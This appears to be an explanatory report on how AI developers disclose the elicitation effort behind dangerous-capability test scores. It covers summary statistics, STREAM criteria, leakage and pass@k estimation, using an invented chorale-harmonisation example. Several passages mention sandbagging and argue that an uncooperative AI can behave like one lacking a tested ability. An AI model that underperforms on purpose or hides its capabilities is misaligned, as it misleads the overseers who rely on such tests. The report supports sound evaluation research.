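# Reporting how hard an AI model was tested: summary statistics in place of full prompts and recipes

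## What elicitation effort is, and why developers withhold the details

Elicitation is the work testers do to get an AI model's best performance on a test. They may rewrite the instructions, give the model tools, let it try a task many times or train it further. This work matters most in tests for dangerous capabilities, which check whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Developers publish the results in a model report, also called a system card or model card. These reports often give little detail on the elicitation behind a score, and developers have reasons to keep the working prompts, code and training data private. As a compromise, they can publish summary figures, such as how many attempts the model had, how much text it could write and what kind of tools it used. Whether an outsider can judge the testing from these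 figures depends first on how elicitation affects a score.

### How a test yields a score

Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, describe a common quick method in which testers put hundreds of questions to a model and score the answers automatically. The developer then compares the score with a threshold, preferably one set in advance. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for model reports, give the example of a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which science undergraduates score 60%. They would take a lower score from a model as strong evidence that it lacks expert skill, and a higher score as a reason for more testing.

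The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) how companies name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without safeguards, then use tests to help decide what to do next. A low score can lead a company to release a model with weaker safeguards.

But a low score can mean either that the model cannot do the task or that the testers did not bring the ability out. The second case is usually called under-elicitation, meaning that testing left the model scoring below what a realistic user or attacker could get from it. The model may have refused to answer, been confused by the prompt, or even underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. McCaslin and colleagues note that readers of model reports may be unable to tell which of these explanations applies. Careful testers can under-elicit too.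 *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, an older post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the developer Anthropic admitted some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, including asking the model to reason step by step. Anthropic added that it thought the resulting gap was small, which the post's author found hard to reconcile with the company's earlier statements.

### A harmless example

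Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model can harmonise a tune in the style of a Bach chorale. The model gets 100 soprano melodies and has to write the alto, tenor and bass parts for each. A program checks each answer against the rules of the style. The developer has decided that a score under 40 will mean the model lacks the skill. The model scores 12 when it gets a one-sentence request and one try at each melody. (The figures are invented.)

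A tester reads the failed answers and finds that many use a notation the checking program cannot read. She rewrites the prompt, the text that sets the model its task, to name the right notation and ask for a plan of the chords before any notes. The score goes to 31. Next she builds a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The model can now run a small program over its draft, find the errors and fix them. This takes more text, so she also raises the token budget, the most text the model may read and write in one attempt, from 2,000 tokens (short pieces of words) to 50,000. The model had been running out of tokens before it could repair the bass line, but now it has room for several drafts and scores 48.

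Next, the tester lets the model try each melody ten times and counts the melody as solved if any attempt passes, a measure called pass@10. This gives a score of 70. She could instead use a stated rule to pick one of the ten answers, which is called best-of-N. Last, she fine-tunes the model, or trains it further, on 300 chorales that are not in the test, and it scores 83.

The developer who stopped at 31 would have concluded that the model could not harmonise chorales. Real gains vary widely by task but can be large. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the AI Security Institute (the British government body that tests advanced models), lists much the same techniques, plus setups in which several copies of a model criticise one another's work. It cites research estimating that such techniques help about as much as training with five to twenty times the computing power.

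Many developers train their models to refuse questions about pathogens, an obstacle that doesn't arise in the chorale test. Testers of dangerous capabilities therefore often use a helpful-only model, a version trained to refuse little or nothing. The Frontier Model Forum recommends this because even attackers with few resources can get past an ordinary model's refusals with jailbreaks (prompts that defeat its safeguards) or basic fine-tuning.

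### Three levels of disclosure

The least a developer can publish is a score, for example that the model harmonised 31 of 100 melodies. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, objects that such a claim, without an account of the elicitation, applies only to one testing configuration. A configuration is a particular combination of prompt, scaffold, tools, settings and model version. The audit also cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which results on some tasks varied much more with elicitation than with model version. Readers can learn little from a model's score on such tasks unless they also know the configuration.

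Summary disclosure adds the amounts and kinds of elicitation. For the score of 31, the developer might report one attempt per melody, at most 2,000 tokens, no tools, three versions of the prompt, no fine-tuning, and four hours of staff time. Readers couldn't rerun the test from these details, but they could see that the developer put very little effort into elicitation and give the score less weight.

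The full recipe is everything needed to repeat the work, including the wording of the prompts, the scaffold's code, any training data, and the settings. Someone with the recipe could run the test again, or read the prompt and notice any problems with it.

That last possibility underlies the main objection to summaries, which is that they hide the choices that matter. A more diligent developer might allow ten attempts and 50,000 tokens, supply a code interpreter, compare fourteen versions of the prompt and spend sixty hours, but never mention the notation in any of the prompts. The summary would look excellent even though the score was only 35. So the objection is half right, at least for chorales. Summary figures are good at showing when a developer made little effort, but bad at showing when the effort was misdirected. A better summary would help with this, for instance by giving the share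 of failures that came from unreadable answers, but only if its author thought to count them.

### Why developers keep recipes private

The first reason is that a recipe may help attackers. A prompt and scaffold that get hazardous biological information out of a model for a tester will also work for anyone else with similar access. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) warns of information hazards, which are risks created by spreading true information, and of drawing attention to a capability that few people had thought to misuse. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

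This is a strong reason to withhold prompts and training data. It is a much weaker reason to withhold counts and budgets, but even these can help an attacker. If a developer reports that 300 training examples were enough to bring out a dangerous skill, an attacker learns that little data is needed. The Forum's experts did not agree on how much to disclose. Many wanted elicitation techniques made public, and the brief suggests a compromise in which developers publish the level of effort, such as hours spent, and general principles, such as the use of tools.

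Leakage is a separate worry. Developers train models on huge amounts of web text, and published test questions end up in it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists ways this happens, including scraped copies of the test files, blog posts and write-ups of solutions, and deliberate inclusion by people who want a higher score. A model that has seen the answers may pass the test without having the skill it is meant to measure.

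The evidence for this is now quite direct. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. One of them, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, wrote out 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a public programming test, and their reference solutions, although none of that text was in its input. When the researchers gave no credit for leaked items, the model's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first of the four to last. This correction is harsh, since a model may well be able to solve a problem that it has also memorised. The study also describes a task in a test called Terminal-Bench that asks for a four-part harmonisation of a chorale and gives no vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, the model Kimi K3.1 Pro stated all four ranges that the hidden test checks. This is weaker evidence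 than the verbatim programming problems, because vocal ranges appear in textbooks.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk of leakage. But *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) points out that the keeper of a private test alone controls access, updates and scoring, so outsiders cannot tell a real gain from favourable selection. Leakage is a reason to withhold test questions, answers and any prompt that contains them, but not a token budget, which reveals no answers.

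Finally, the methods have commercial value. The Frontier Model Forum cites proprietary concerns as one reason to keep training data private, and McCaslin and colleagues designed their standard so that developers would not have to reveal proprietary methods. If good elicitation can be worth several times the computing power spent on training, a competitor would benefit from copying it. A scaffold that helps a model through a hacking exercise may also help it write software for customers. Outsiders have the least cause to defer to this reason, because it protects the company rather than the public, and a developer whose elicitation was poor could invoke it as easily as one whose elicitation was good.

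### What "thorough" means

People who ask whether the testing was thorough usually want to know how much the testers tried, whether they tried the right things, and whether trying more would have helped.

Summary figures show how much testing was done. The diligent developer's ten attempts and sixty hours are a lot for a hundred melodies. Judging whether more effort would have helped requires a curve showing the score at several levels of effort. If the score hardly moves between the fifth attempt and the tenth, an eleventh is unlikely to add much. This flat stretch is called a plateau, and it is easy to read too much into one. The diligent developer would probably find a plateau in the mid-thirties, because most of the attempts share the notation fault. More attempts of the same kind would not have helped, but adding one sentence to the prompt would have. Whether the testers tried the right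 things is therefore the hardest of the three questions to settle from numbers, and the objection to summaries is strongest there.

All three answers also depend on whom the developer is worried about. An amateur with a phone app gets one plain answer to one plain request. Ten attempts would be little help to someone who cannot read music and so could not pick out the good one. A funded team that holds the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can build the scaffold, do the fine-tuning and check every bar. The hurried developer's 31 may be about right or even too high for the amateur, but it is far too low for the team.

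The AI Security Institute notes that malicious actors also differ in their skill at elicitation, in the expertise needed to write prompts and assess the output, and in their computing power. McCaslin and colleagues describe one such actor as a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree. The Frontier Model Forum says that testers should set their effort by what the relevant adversaries could realistically achieve, and add some margin because techniques keep improving after a model's release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company half marks on this point because it promised prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use in its framework but never related them to what an attacker would do.

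### Why "cannot" needs more evidence than "can"

If a model correctly harmonises a melody it has never seen, even once, that shows it can do so, however little effort went into the testing, but a hundred failures show only that it did not succeed in the configurations tried. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) describes a developer's result as a lower bound on capability, because an outsider with a better scaffold or more computing power can exceed what the developer achieved with its own prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning budget. The paper concludes that developers should publish the result as a lower bound, together with the conditions of the elicitation. A developer who claims that a model lacks an ability is making a claim about configurations nobody tried, and needs evidence of effort to justify it.

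More elicitation effort does not always reveal what a model can do. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) uses a formal model of testing to argue that an uncooperative AI system can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability being tested. It argues that stronger elicitation does not remove this limit, though changing the evaluator can. This is the worst case, and more effort does help with more ordinary problems such as bad prompts and small budgets. Still, *The Singapore Consensus* (2025) judged that tests in general could not yet rule out a given harmful capability.

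Some of the experts whom the Frontier Model Forum consulted argue that developers should disclose more when they report that a model lacks a dangerous ability than when they report that it has one. They reason that if the model really lacks the ability, the recipe that failed to elicit it is less hazardous to publish, so the argument for secrecy is weakest where readers most need the details. This assumes that the recipe will keep failing, but prompts and training data that elicit nothing dangerous from this year's model may work on next year's, and nobody can withdraw them once they are public.

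## Deciding what a summary should contain

In its March 2025 brief on biology tests, the Frontier Model Forum sorts the facts about a test into three tiers. The first tier is for the public. It contains the research question, the general field of biology, the kind of test, an example question without its hazardous details, the headline results and the study's limitations. The second tier is for trusted networks, such as government agencies, known researchers, other developers and key vendors. It contains full threat models, in-depth methods and details of "model enhancements", the Forum's term for elicitation techniques such as scaffolding and fine-tuning. The third tier is for those who must guard against the risk, usually the developer and sometimes a government agency. It contains specific vulnerabilities and any training data that made the model better at a biology test.

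Under these tiers, a public reader would learn the score and the kind of test but very little about the elicitation. The compromise of publishing hours spent or general principles appears only in the brief's eighth footnote. It fits poorly with the brief's table, which puts even "high-level" model enhancements in the second tier. A developer could cite the brief to justify publishing a paragraph on elicitation or nothing about it.

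Staff hours alone are also a poor measure of how hard a model was tested. Testers can have software write and compare hundreds of prompts overnight, using almost no staff time, or they can spend a month fixing a scaffold that never works. Total hours for a whole model report are even less useful, because readers can't tell how many went into the test they care about.

### How much detail to ask for

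By default, the Forum withholds information, sharing it with a wider circle only when there is high confidence that it will do no harm there. The STREAM standard, published by McCaslin and colleagues in August 2025, instead calls for developers to publish every relevant detail of the elicitation that isn't sensitive. They can hold back sensitive details without losing credit if they show them to an independent body that vouches for the work in the report. Developers following either document would probably withhold a working jailbreak. The two differ on the many details that might conceivably help an attacker, which the Forum would withhold and STREAM would have developers publish.

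STREAM has 28 criteria. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum on a criterion and a full point for meeting all of it. The main criterion on elicitation is 3(iii). Its minimum is a list of methods, covering how the testers prompted the model, how they sampled its answers, whether it had tools or a scaffold, and any fine-tuning. Full credit requires much more:

- a description of the fine-tuning dataset
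- an account of how the testers designed the prompts, with examples if possible
- the ceilings on tokens and time
- the sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the model's choice of words

The hurried developer from the chorale test could earn the half point with one sentence admitting how little testing it did. STREAM scores cover the reporting, and readers have to judge the testing themselves, so this is a smaller flaw than it seems.

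The diligent developer, who never told the model which notation to use, is a harder case. Nearly everything STREAM requires for full credit would make this developer look good. The exception is the example prompt, where a musician who knew how the checking program worked might notice that notation was never mentioned. Here STREAM requires part of the full recipe, not just a summary. Developers of biology tests will often say, often correctly, that they can't publish a prompt. But they may be able to publish the instructions on how to set out an answer, which seldom contain anything dangerous and are where mistakes like the missing notation tend to be.

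Criterion 3(ii), on safeguards, requires developers at minimum to state which safeguards were active and whether the testers tried to get round them. For full credit, they must also say how hard the testers tried, or why they didn't, and how far refusals affected the results. STREAM's sample answer, written for an invented model, reports 47 jailbreaking techniques from an internal team that spent 240 person-hours on this and related work. The number of techniques is easy to inflate, because variants of one trick can be counted separately. The number of questions the model still refused is more informative, because it measures what the effort achieved.

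Developers can't avoid the problem by testing only a helpful-only model. McCaslin and colleagues cite an OpenAI model card in which the version with safeguards outscored the version without them on two chemical and biological tests. Because the training that removes refusals may damage other abilities, McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing both versions. Under criterion 3(i), developers should report which versions they tested and, if none was the released model, how the released model's capabilities might differ.

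Under criterion 4(ii), a report should give a measure of statistical uncertainty, such as a confidence interval, and the number of runs behind each result. These details are easy to get wrong. STREAM's own sample text describes the same average as coming from ten runs of the test in one place and five in another.

### Showing what each technique added

A list of methods doesn't show how each one affected the score. Criterion 4(iii) therefore covers ablations, which are repeats of the test with part of the setup changed or removed. A developer earns half a point by reporting results under at least one major variation, such as different tools or safeguards, or by stating that it ran none. Full credit requires summary statistics for the variations or, if the developer ran none, an explanation of why. This is generous, because running out of time would count as an explanation.

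STREAM illustrates the format with a table of invented results. The invented model averages 47.3% with standard elicitation and 52.6% with additional scaffolding. It reaches 63.7% when the testers keep the scaffolding, extend the token and time limits and take the best of five answers.

This small table is informative, but less so than it first appears. The average with scaffolding is 5.3 points higher than the average without it, but the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 47.9% to 57.3% with scaffolding and 42.1% to 52.5% without. If the two sets of runs are independent, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 12 points. The final step adds another 11.1 points, which is too much to put down to chance, but it changes the limits and the selection rule together, so a reader can't tell which helped.

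The difference matters for judging the risk because an attacker can buy more tokens but may have no way to tell which of five answers is best. In STREAM's sample description of elicitation, best-of-N means keeping the highest-scoring answer, and an attacker has no answer key to score with. Changing one thing per row of the table would have separated the two effects, and would have required one more run of the test.

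Even so, the table shows that the score was still rising when the testers stopped, which a list of methods could not show. A reader would know not to treat 63.7%, let alone 47.3%, as the most the model could do. McCaslin and colleagues add that routinely reporting ablations will make it harder for developers to publish only the conditions that suit them.

Ablation tables can leak more than other summaries because they rank the techniques. A row labeled "additional scaffolding" reveals very little. But if the row named a particular scientific database, and access to it doubled the score on a weapons-related test, an attacker would know what to build first. Developers can use broad labels and keep the numbers exact to reduce this risk.

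### Fields that go missing

General reporting formats for AI tests require less detail about elicitation. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short card that lists the benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), metric and score for each ability. One column is for zero-shot results, where the prompt contained no worked examples, and another is for results from any other kind of prompting. The sample card has no columns for attempts, token budgets or scaffolds, though the paper lists compute cost among the fields that might be added later.

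When they filled in cards for three models from public documents, they found 13 benchmark scores for Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 but could not establish the metric or the prompting method for any of them. They entered all 13 in the column for alternative prompting. Someone who saw only the card would conclude that Google had used something other than zero-shot prompts, though this was unclear from the public documents. Any disclosure form will have to deal with missing information, so it needs separate entries for "none" and "not reported".

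*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measured how common such gaps are. Its tool gathers public test results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and checks each record for the settings needed to run the test again. These are the temperature and the token limit, plus the scaffold, evaluation plan and evaluation limits for an agentic test, in which the model acts through tools over many steps.

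Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of these settings. The token limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For agentic tests, the plan and the limits were always missing. The tool also found 180 pairs of model and benchmark for which both the developer and an outside tester had reported results. On average, the outside testers' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers' contained 0.0%.

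Those figures may overstate how much developers leave unreported. The tool draws on leaderboards, testing software and volunteers' contributions, so a token limit that a developer mentioned only in a PDF could count as missing. Developers may also document tests for dangerous capabilities better than other tests. But secrecy can't explain much of the gap, because knowing the token limit on a public mathematics benchmark would barely help an attacker. A more likely reason is that nobody required developers to report it.

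However, the settings that Ghosh and colleagues check would not have exposed the diligent developer's mistake. Being able to repeat a test is useful, but it doesn't show that the test was well aimed. Anyone who reran the developer's test with the same temperature, token limit and prompt would get about 35 again and might take this as confirmation.

Guidance for testers comes closer to what is needed. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released draft practices for benchmark tests. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, lists analysing and reporting results as one of the draft's three parts. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on this draft with more specific advice for outside evaluators, mainly on tests that don't involve agents.

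The network tells evaluators to record each change to the setup, why they made it and how it affected the score, along with the settings they discarded. It also tells them to read transcripts of failed runs, sort the failures by type, and tune the setup on a development set, a group of tasks kept separate from those used for the final score. It describes tuning without a separate development set as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

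As a rule of thumb, the network suggests starting with 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping the rest for the final score. On a small test, this split would make the final score much less precise. If the chorale developer kept only 25 of the 100 melodies for the final score, the margin of error on a result of 35% would grow from about 9 points either way to about 19. A developer with few tasks would do better to find extra ones for tuning.

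The same guidance describes summary statistics such as average accuracy as "insufficient on their own" and recommends that evaluators retain full logs. Evaluators can do this without publishing the logs, so the recommendation is compatible with summary disclosure. With the logs, they can easily count the refusals, the attempts that ran out of tokens and the discarded prompts.

### A one-page form

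The form below combines these requests. Most of its fields come from STREAM. The fields for discarded prompts, separate tuning tasks and types of failure follow the International Network's advice on keeping records, except that here the developer publishes the counts. The last column shows which question each field helps to answer: how much the testers tried, whether they tried the right things, or whether trying more would have helped.

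| Field | What a reader learns | What it could leak | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and safeguards | Whether the tested model matches the released one, and which safeguards were on | That a less guarded version exists | Right things |
| Refusals | How many tasks the model still refused, and the hours spent getting round its safeguards | How well the safeguards resist attack | How much; right things |
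| Attempts and selection rule | Tries per task, and who or what picked the answer | Almost nothing | How much |
| Limits per attempt | Ceilings on tokens, time and cost, and the share of attempts that reached them | The rough price of an attack | How much; would more help |
| Sampling and reasoning settings | Whether the testers ran the model at full strength | Almost nothing | Right things |
| Tools and scaffold | The kinds of tools, and whether the scaffold is public or custom | Which kinds of tools are worth building | Right things |
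| Prompts | Versions tried and discarded, and the exact instructions on answer format | Little, if the hazardous part stays private | How much; right things |
| Fine-tuning | The method, the kind of data and its rough size | How little data is enough | How much; right things |
| Staff time | Hours spent on this test alone, and the testers' expertise | The labour an attack would need | How much |
| Tuning tasks | Whether the testers tuned the setup on the tasks they scored | Nothing | None directly, but tuning on scored tasks can inflate the result |
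| Results by setup | What each change added, with the number of runs and the uncertainty | Which technique matters most | Right things; would more help |
| Failures | Why a random sample of attempts failed | Which faults to fix first | Right things |

For every field, the developer can also enter "none", "withheld" or "not recorded". These are different admissions, and a blank would blur them.

The most sensitive fields are fine-tuning, refusals and results by setup. The developer can make them safer to publish by reporting them less precisely. For fine-tuning, it can write "hundreds of examples" instead of 300, which still lets a reader judge whether the effort was serious. For failures, broad types such as "refused", "unreadable", "out of tokens" and "wrong" are enough.

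How much to publish should also depend on the result, as the Forum's brief recommends for many of its own categories. A developer that reports no dangerous ability should publish the whole form, while one that finds the ability could share the three sensitive fields only with trusted recipients.

The form shouldn't take long to complete if the testers have kept the records that the International Network recommends. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their own standard and found that many criteria needed only a few sentences. The last field takes the longest because someone has to read the failed attempts.

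### The form filled in

The diligent chorale developer's form might look like this. All the figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version and safeguards | Released version, all safeguards on |
| Refusals | None, so no attempt to get round the safeguards |
| Attempts and selection rule | 10 per melody; a melody counts as solved if any attempt passes the checking program |
| Limits per attempt | 50,000 tokens; 4% of attempts reached the limit |
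| Sampling and reasoning settings | Temperature 1.0; highest reasoning setting |
| Tools and scaffold | Code interpreter in a custom scaffold |
| Prompts | 14 versions tried, 13 discarded; format instruction: "Write out the alto, tenor and bass parts in full" |
| Fine-tuning | None |
| Staff time | 60 hours; one engineer and one music graduate |
| Tuning tasks | 40 other melodies, none of them in the test |
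| Results by setup | Plain prompt, one attempt, 2,000 tokens: 12. Best prompt: 14. Limit raised to 50,000 tokens: 17. Code interpreter added: 22. Five attempts: 34. Ten attempts: 35 (one run; 95% interval 26 to 45) |
| Failures | 65 melodies unsolved. One failed attempt read for each of 40 chosen at random: 26 in a notation the program could not read, 9 broke the rules of the style, 3 ran out of tokens, 2 unclear |

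Until the last row, this looks like a careful test of a model that isn't very good at harmony. The developer worked for sixty hours, kept the tuning tasks separate and allowed the model long outputs. The results by setup also plateau, with a gain of only one point when the attempts doubled from five to ten. The format instruction hints at the real problem, but only to a reader who knows that the program accepts just one notation.

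The last row shows that in 26 of the 40 failures, the program never judged the music. If the sample is typical, the same is true of about 42 of the 65 unsolved melodies. If just five of those 42 answers contained a correct harmonisation, the score would reach the threshold of 40 and the developer could no longer claim that the model lacked the skill.

The developer would probably never publish this form, because anyone who checked 40 failures and found 26 unreadable would correct the prompt and run the test again. The best argument for asking about failures is that a developer has to read them to report the count, and will find many of its own mistakes before an outsider needs to.

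The form works less well for testing mistakes that don't show in the model's answers. In the original example, the tester's better prompt also asked the model to plan its chords before writing any notes. Suppose another developer gets the notation right but never thinks to ask for a plan. The model writes legible parts that break the rules of the style, and the testers correctly record this. A reader of the form can't tell whether the model lacked the skill or just needed to plan first. The criticism that summaries hide the choices that matter still holds here, because the form can't count techniques nobody tried. The results by setup offer only a hint. If fourteen prompts changed the score by just two points, either the wording makes little difference or the prompts were much alike.

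## Reading attempt counts and pass-at-k curves

The diligent chorale developer's form reported ten attempts per melody, with a score of 34 after five attempts and 35 after ten. Figures like these are of little use to an attacker, but readers can easily infer too much from them. Ten attempts may be far too few for some claims, even if they are plenty for others.

### How testers calculate pass@k

The obvious way to measure pass@5 is to let the model try each task five times and count the tasks with at least one success. The result is noisy, because each task contributes a single yes or no. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced a better method along with OpenAI's programming model Codex. Testers make more attempts than they need, n in total, and count the successes, c. They then calculate the chance that k attempts picked at random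 from the n would include at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The top of the fraction counts the choices that contain only failures, so the fraction is the chance of picking no successes.

Suppose the model tries one melody 20 times and succeeds twice. There are 15,504 ways to pick five of the 20 attempts, and 8,568 of them include only failures. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 8,568/15,504, or 0.447. The developer repeats this for every melody and averages the results.

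Chen and colleagues show that calculating pass-at-5 directly from the observed success rate gives a result that is too low on average, with the largest error when there are few attempts. For the success rate of 10%, that calculation is 1 − 0.9^5, which gives 0.410.

The formula works only when n is at least as large as k, and a report should give both. *PythonSaga* (2024), a paper on programming tests, notes that most code models come with a pass@1 score but that n varies widely. The developers of one model, StarCoder, used 200 attempts per problem for open models and 20 for models they reached through a company's interface. Both results are called pass@1, but the one based on 200 attempts is more precise.

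Temperature also affects the curve. For one small version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt but 0.8 for a hundred. Higher temperatures make the attempts more varied, and variety helps pass@k because only one attempt has to succeed. A developer who draws the whole curve at the best temperature for a single attempt will understate what a persistent user could get.

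### What a curve adds to an average

Suppose three models each succeed on 10% of their attempts. The first has a 10% chance on every task. The third always succeeds on a tenth of the tasks and never on the rest. The second lies in between, with most tasks close to impossible, a few nearly certain and some in the middle. (Its success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves that researchers often use for this purpose, with parameters 0.1 and 0.9.)

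| Success rates across tasks | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every task | 10% | 41% | 65% | over 99% |
| Widely spread | 10% | 21% | 26% | 41% |
| 100% on a tenth of tasks, 0% on the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

These models pose very different risks. Someone willing to try a hundred times could get almost anything on the test out of the first model, but repeated attempts wouldn't help with the third. If a developer publishes only the average, readers can't tell these two models apart.

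The average single-attempt score still limits the possible values of pass@k. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the figure in the first row is the highest possible for a given average, because any variation in difficulty lowers the curve. From the chorale model's single-attempt score of 12%, a reader could have worked out that pass@10 lay between 12% and 72%. Publishing the measured pass@10 would replace that range with a single figure.

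Variation in difficulty also makes the total number of attempts a poor guide to precision. Bay and Yearick borrow a correction from survey research, where interviewing ten members of one household reveals less than interviewing ten strangers. If ρ is the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same task, n attempts at it are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. In the table's middle row ρ is 0.5, so ten attempts are equivalent to about 1.8. A test with 100 melodies and ten attempts at each would then measure the average success rate about as precisely as single attempts at 180 different melodies. A report that gives a total of 1,000 attempts should therefore also give the number of tasks.

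This correction applies to the average, not to pass@k. More attempts at the same melody barely make the average more precise, but they are the only way to find out whether the model solves that melody once in fifty tries.

### What a run of failures can rule out

If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be fairly high. A model with a success rate of p fails ten times in a row with probability (1 − p)^10. This is about 5% at p = 26%, so ten failures give a one-sided 95% upper bound of 26%. Dividing three by the number of attempts approximates this bound, giving 30% for ten failed attempts and 3% for a hundred.

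Suppose a model's true success rate is 2% per attempt. A tester who makes ten attempts has an 82% chance of seeing no success and may conclude that the model can't do the task. A user who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The tester would need 149 attempts without a success to rule out a 2% rate with 95% confidence.

Testers can pool failures across tasks, but this estimates the average success rate, not the rate on each task. If the model failed all ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, its average success rate is probably below 0.3%. That average is still compatible with a 26% success rate on one task and zero on the other 99. One such task would hardly affect a general measure of skill, but it might be the only task that matters in a test of whether a model can help with a weapon.

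These bounds assume that each attempt starts fresh and has the same chance of success. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) make the same assumption in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* and note that it excludes methods in which each attempt builds on the last, such as repairing code after seeing an error message or adjusting a jailbreak after a refusal. Determined users work this way. Someone who rewrites the request after each failure may need far fewer than 100 attempts, and counts of identical attempts can't show how many.

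### Predicting many attempts from a few

Testers can rarely run thousands of attempts per task, especially when each attempt takes an AI agent hours, but a popular model may receive billions of requests a day. Researchers have therefore tried to predict pass-at-k at large values of k from results at small ones.

Much of this work uses data from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), in which models tried mathematics and programming problems up to 10,000 times each. One model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software faults with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts, when the best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Gemma-2B, a much smaller model, solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt at each and 7.1% with 10,000. A tester who stopped at ten attempts per problem would have measured 0.2% at most. These models are now old,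 but the same statistical problem applies to new ones.

Brown and colleagues found that many of the curves roughly followed a power law, a simple formula that a tester could extend to larger numbers of attempts. This was puzzling because, on any single task, the chance of having failed every time shrinks by the same factor with each attempt, which is much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the difference to a small number of very hard tasks. Once the model has solved the easier tasks, these account for most of the remaining failures and slow the average improvement. This also explains why the curve for one Llama 3 model rose faster than a power law. Attackers eventually broke that model's safeguards on every prompt tried, so it had no group of very hard prompts.

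This makes the end of the curve hard to predict, because it depends on the tasks that a small test measures worst. In ten attempts, a task that the model solves once in 500 tries will usually produce ten failures, the same result as a task that it never solves.

Kazdan and colleagues compared several prediction methods by giving each a small share of the attempts from existing datasets, then checking its forecasts against results from 10,000 attempts per problem. The most common approach, extending a straight line on a logarithmic plot, did badly and often predicted success rates above 100%. The method from Schaeffer and colleagues consistently forecast scores that were too low for large numbers of attempts, so it would understate the risk from a harmful skill. Fitting a beta distribution directly to the counts of successes and failures gave the most accurate forecasts, but the data couldn't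 test forecasts for success rates below about one in 10,000.

A good record on past data doesn't remove the underlying difficulty. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that n attempts per task generally determine pass@k only up to k = n, however many tasks the test contains. The three models in the table above are the simplest case. With one attempt per task, all three would pass about a tenth of the time, and a million extra tasks would not distinguish them. A second attempt per task would, but other mixtures of easy and hard tasks would still give matching results with two attempts.

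Singh and Singh took four combinations of model and test from the data of Brown and colleagues and examined how well 16 attempts per task could predict the results of 1,000. Even with unlimited tasks, the highest possible value for the share left unsolved was 1.5 times the lowest in the best case and more than 2,600 times the lowest in the worst. With 64 attempts per task, the uncertainty in the worst case, which was on a mathematics test, fell to about 3%. A developer with a fixed budget who wants to make claims about persistent users should therefore consider running more attempts on fewer tasks.

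They recommend that reports separate measurements from forecasts and state the assumptions behind each forecast. For example, a report could list a pass@10 of 35% as a measurement and a pass@1,000 of 40% as a forecast that depends on a guess about how many tasks are nearly impossible.

The same paper gives a simple bound that readers can apply to published figures. It uses only the number of tasks the model never solved, which for the diligent developer was 65 out of 100 after ten attempts. If the melodies are a random sample of their kind, the 95% bounds put pass@100 between 26% and over 99%, a range too wide to be of much use.

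The developer's curve narrows this considerably. Between five and ten attempts, the number of unsolved melodies fell from 66 to 65. Later batches of five can't solve a larger share of the remaining melodies, because the easier ones are solved first. Going from ten attempts to 100 takes 18 more batches, so at least 65 × (65/66)^18 melodies, or about 49, would remain unsolved, and pass@100 is at most about 51%. The calculation treats both scores as exact, but it is sensitive to small errors in them. If the score after five attempts had been 33 instead of 34, the ceiling would rise to 62%. Both ceilings are above the developer's threshold of 40, so a curve that looks flat at ten attempts doesn't rule out a more persistent user reaching that threshold.

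Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address the related problem of predicting how dangerous the worst of many different user requests will be. For each request in a small test set, they measured the probability of a harmful answer, then extended the trend in the ten highest probabilities. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth in 86% of misuse cases. Across all the settings they tried for this kind of forecast, the figure was 72%, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time. With a margin of a factor of ten, a forecast of 1% could mean 0.1% or 10%. The study also assumed that later requests would resemble the test set, but attackers who adapt to the model have reason to send requests that don't.

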